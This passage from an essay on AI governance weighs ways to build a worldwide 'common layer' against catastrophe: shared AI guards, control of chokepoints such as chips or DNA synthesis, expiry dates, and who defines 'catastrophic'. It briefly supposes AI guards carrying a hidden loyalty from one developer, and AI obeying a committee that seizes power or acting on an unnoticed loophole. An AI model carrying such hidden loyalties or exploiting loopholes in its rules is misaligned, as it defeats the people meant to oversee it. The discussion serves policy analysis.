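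AI guards are also vulnerable if one developer builds them all, because a single hidden loyalty can corrupt every guard, just as one event could capture all three key-holders for chips. Forethought adds that buying from several suppliers isn't enough if they all used the same company's AI to design their products.

### Control of one chokepoint

The layer could instead control one thing that every serious attacker needs, such as advanced chips or made-to-order DNA. Its operator wouldn't need an army and wouldn't know what people were saying to their assistants. Hurwicz mentions car parks where devices slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, so there doesn't have to be a guard, let alone one stronger than the driver.

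A chokepoint works best if it is essential for causing a catastrophe and unimportant for nearly everything else. Long pieces of smallpox DNA come close to this. Hardly anyone needs them, so a company that refuses to make them gains little power over its customers. But an attacker who can make the DNA at home, or use a different weapon, can avoid the restriction.

Computing power has the opposite problem. It is hard to do without, so controlling it could stop many kinds of attack, but hospitals, banks and newspapers need it too. A comment on Forethought's newsletter compares AI systems that help people reach agreements to financial infrastructure, whose owners can shape a market without owning the businesses in it. An operator who controls most of the world's computing power would be in a similar position. A chokepoint that can prevent more kinds of attack is also likely to give its operator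 control over more ordinary activities.

A narrow chokepoint can also become a broad one. Chips for training AI might matter to a few companies at first and later run most of the economy. Similarly, Forethought argues that regulators should judge factories by what they could make, not by what they make now. A factory that makes delivery drones may be able to switch quickly and quietly to weapons.

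Someone must also protect the chokepoint from governments. A DNA company can turn away a cultist but probably not the army of the country where it operates. If other countries agree to defend the company, the common layer again depends on general military strength. If they don't, the layer protects only against individuals, and restraining governments is left to treaties or deterrence. People who mainly fear a lone attacker with a personal AI may find this compromise acceptable.

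### An expiry date

The world may need a strong layer only for a dangerous period, until engineers have installed better defences. If the layer expired after ten years, a badly written rule would do harm only until then, and anyone who wanted to keep the layer would have to argue for it in public. People might also agree more readily to a temporary restriction, which matters if there is little time to negotiate.

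But someone has to make the layer end. Krier's sovereign can't reliably bind itself, and a guardian with overwhelming force could likewise ignore its expiry date. *Cyber security and the Leviathan* identifies another problem with Hobbes's bargain. People obey because they want protection from a threat, so the ruler benefits if they keep feeling threatened. The operator of a common layer would benefit in the same way, and might also be the only one with good information about the threat.

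Suppose the operator reports that it prevented 40 attacks last year. Publishing the details could teach other attackers, but without them voters can't tell 40 serious plots from 40 false alarms. A year with no plots wouldn't show whether the layer is still needed, since the danger may have passed or the layer may have deterred everyone. Independent investigators could confidentially examine a random sample of the cases, which would at least expose an operator who made them up.

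Even a sincere operator could face a bad choice on the day the common layer is due to end. If the defences weren't ready, ending the layer would be reckless, and an attacker could have waited for that date. If the operator could grant itself an extension, the deadline would barely constrain it. A better rule would end the layer unless an outside body voted to renew it, for one short period at a time. That body would need to keep enough power to enforce a refusal to renew.

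The technology must also allow the layer to end safely. Under Buterin's soft pause, every locked machine would stop permanently if the key-holders disbanded and stopped sending signatures. A lock with a real expiry date would have to open by itself on a fixed day. This would prevent anyone from using it to keep power after that day, but also from extending it in an emergency.

### Who decides what counts as catastrophic

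All four limits depend on people knowing which actions the layer should block. Intent alignment was meant to let developers avoid deciding which moral theory is correct. A common layer still requires part of that decision, because someone has to define "catastrophic". Defining it is a much smaller task than writing a complete set of values, and people who disagree about religion, money and freedom can still agree that nobody should cause a plague.

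Even in this case, the boundary is unclear. Judged by deaths alone, a virus that killed 500 million people would fall short of both Bostrom's threshold for devastation and Nielsen's for a "recipe for ruin", though almost everyone would want a layer to stop it.

People who agree that a plague would be catastrophic may also disagree about how much risk of one to accept. Suppose a laboratory's vaccine research saves 2,000 lives a year, but each year there is a one-in-100,000 chance of a leak that kills 100 million people. Leaks would kill an average of 1,000 people a year, so someone who counts expected lives would allow the research. Someone else would forbid it because they think losing 100 million people at once is worse than losing the same number over centuries, since it could also destroy the institutions that survivors depend on. Measuring the risk more accurately wouldn't settle this,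 because they disagree about how much to value avoiding the worst outcome.

Overthrowing a government is a harder case. Forethought wants AI to refuse to help with coups, which is a good rule in a working democracy. In a dictatorship, a revolt by army officers may be the only way to restore elections, and a worldwide rule against it would protect the dictator. If the layer blocked only illegitimate seizures of power, somebody would have to decide which governments were legitimate. Forethought's recommendations are written for democracies, so they don't directly address this problem.

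One of its more tentative ideas is that governments could ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against their own citizens and leave any human uprising to human soldiers, who can refuse to shoot. This would avoid part of the problem, because the layer wouldn't have to judge whose cause was just. But the ban would also make it harder for a good government to defeat a violent minority, so even a rule about weapons favours some political outcomes over others.

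Propaganda is disputed for different reasons. In a comment on the night-watchman proposal, a reader imagines the United States or China telling a superintelligence to disrupt the other country's culture. This could do enormous harm, but the reader doubts that anyone can define illegitimate influence clearly. Sending every citizen a lie tailored to their fears seems easy to forbid. But a foreign broadcaster that truthfully reports a massacre might also bring down a government, and that government would call the report an attack. A ban on false statements would forbid the lies and allow the report, but it would also allow a campaign that misled people with carefully selected facts.

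Somebody will have to interpret the list, however carefully people write it. Forethought considers having AI follow what the writers of a rule meant, but the writers could then claim intentions that nobody else had seen in the text. AI could instead follow a committee's rulings, but the committee might rule that it should run the country itself. If a supreme court did this today, soldiers would probably ignore the ruling, but AI trained to accept every ruling would obey it. An AI that relied on its own reading of the text might act on a loophole that nobody had noticed.

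Forethought suggests that AI might predict what the committee would decide if its members were sane and acting in good faith. This would prevent the most obvious abuse, but good faith is hard to define precisely enough to train an AI. Forethought's firmest recommendation is to test the rules and the AI on a vast number of unusual cases before anyone relies on them. The tests would reveal many surprises, but people would still have to agree on the right answer in disputed cases.

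Leaving coups and propaganda off the list would keep the layer small and let each country deal with them under its own laws. Defenders of a stronger layer can reply that the omission is also a moral choice, and that it would harm people whose governments won't protect them. Their opponents can point out that nobody could switch away from a worldwide layer the way they can switch away from an assistant whose values they dislike.
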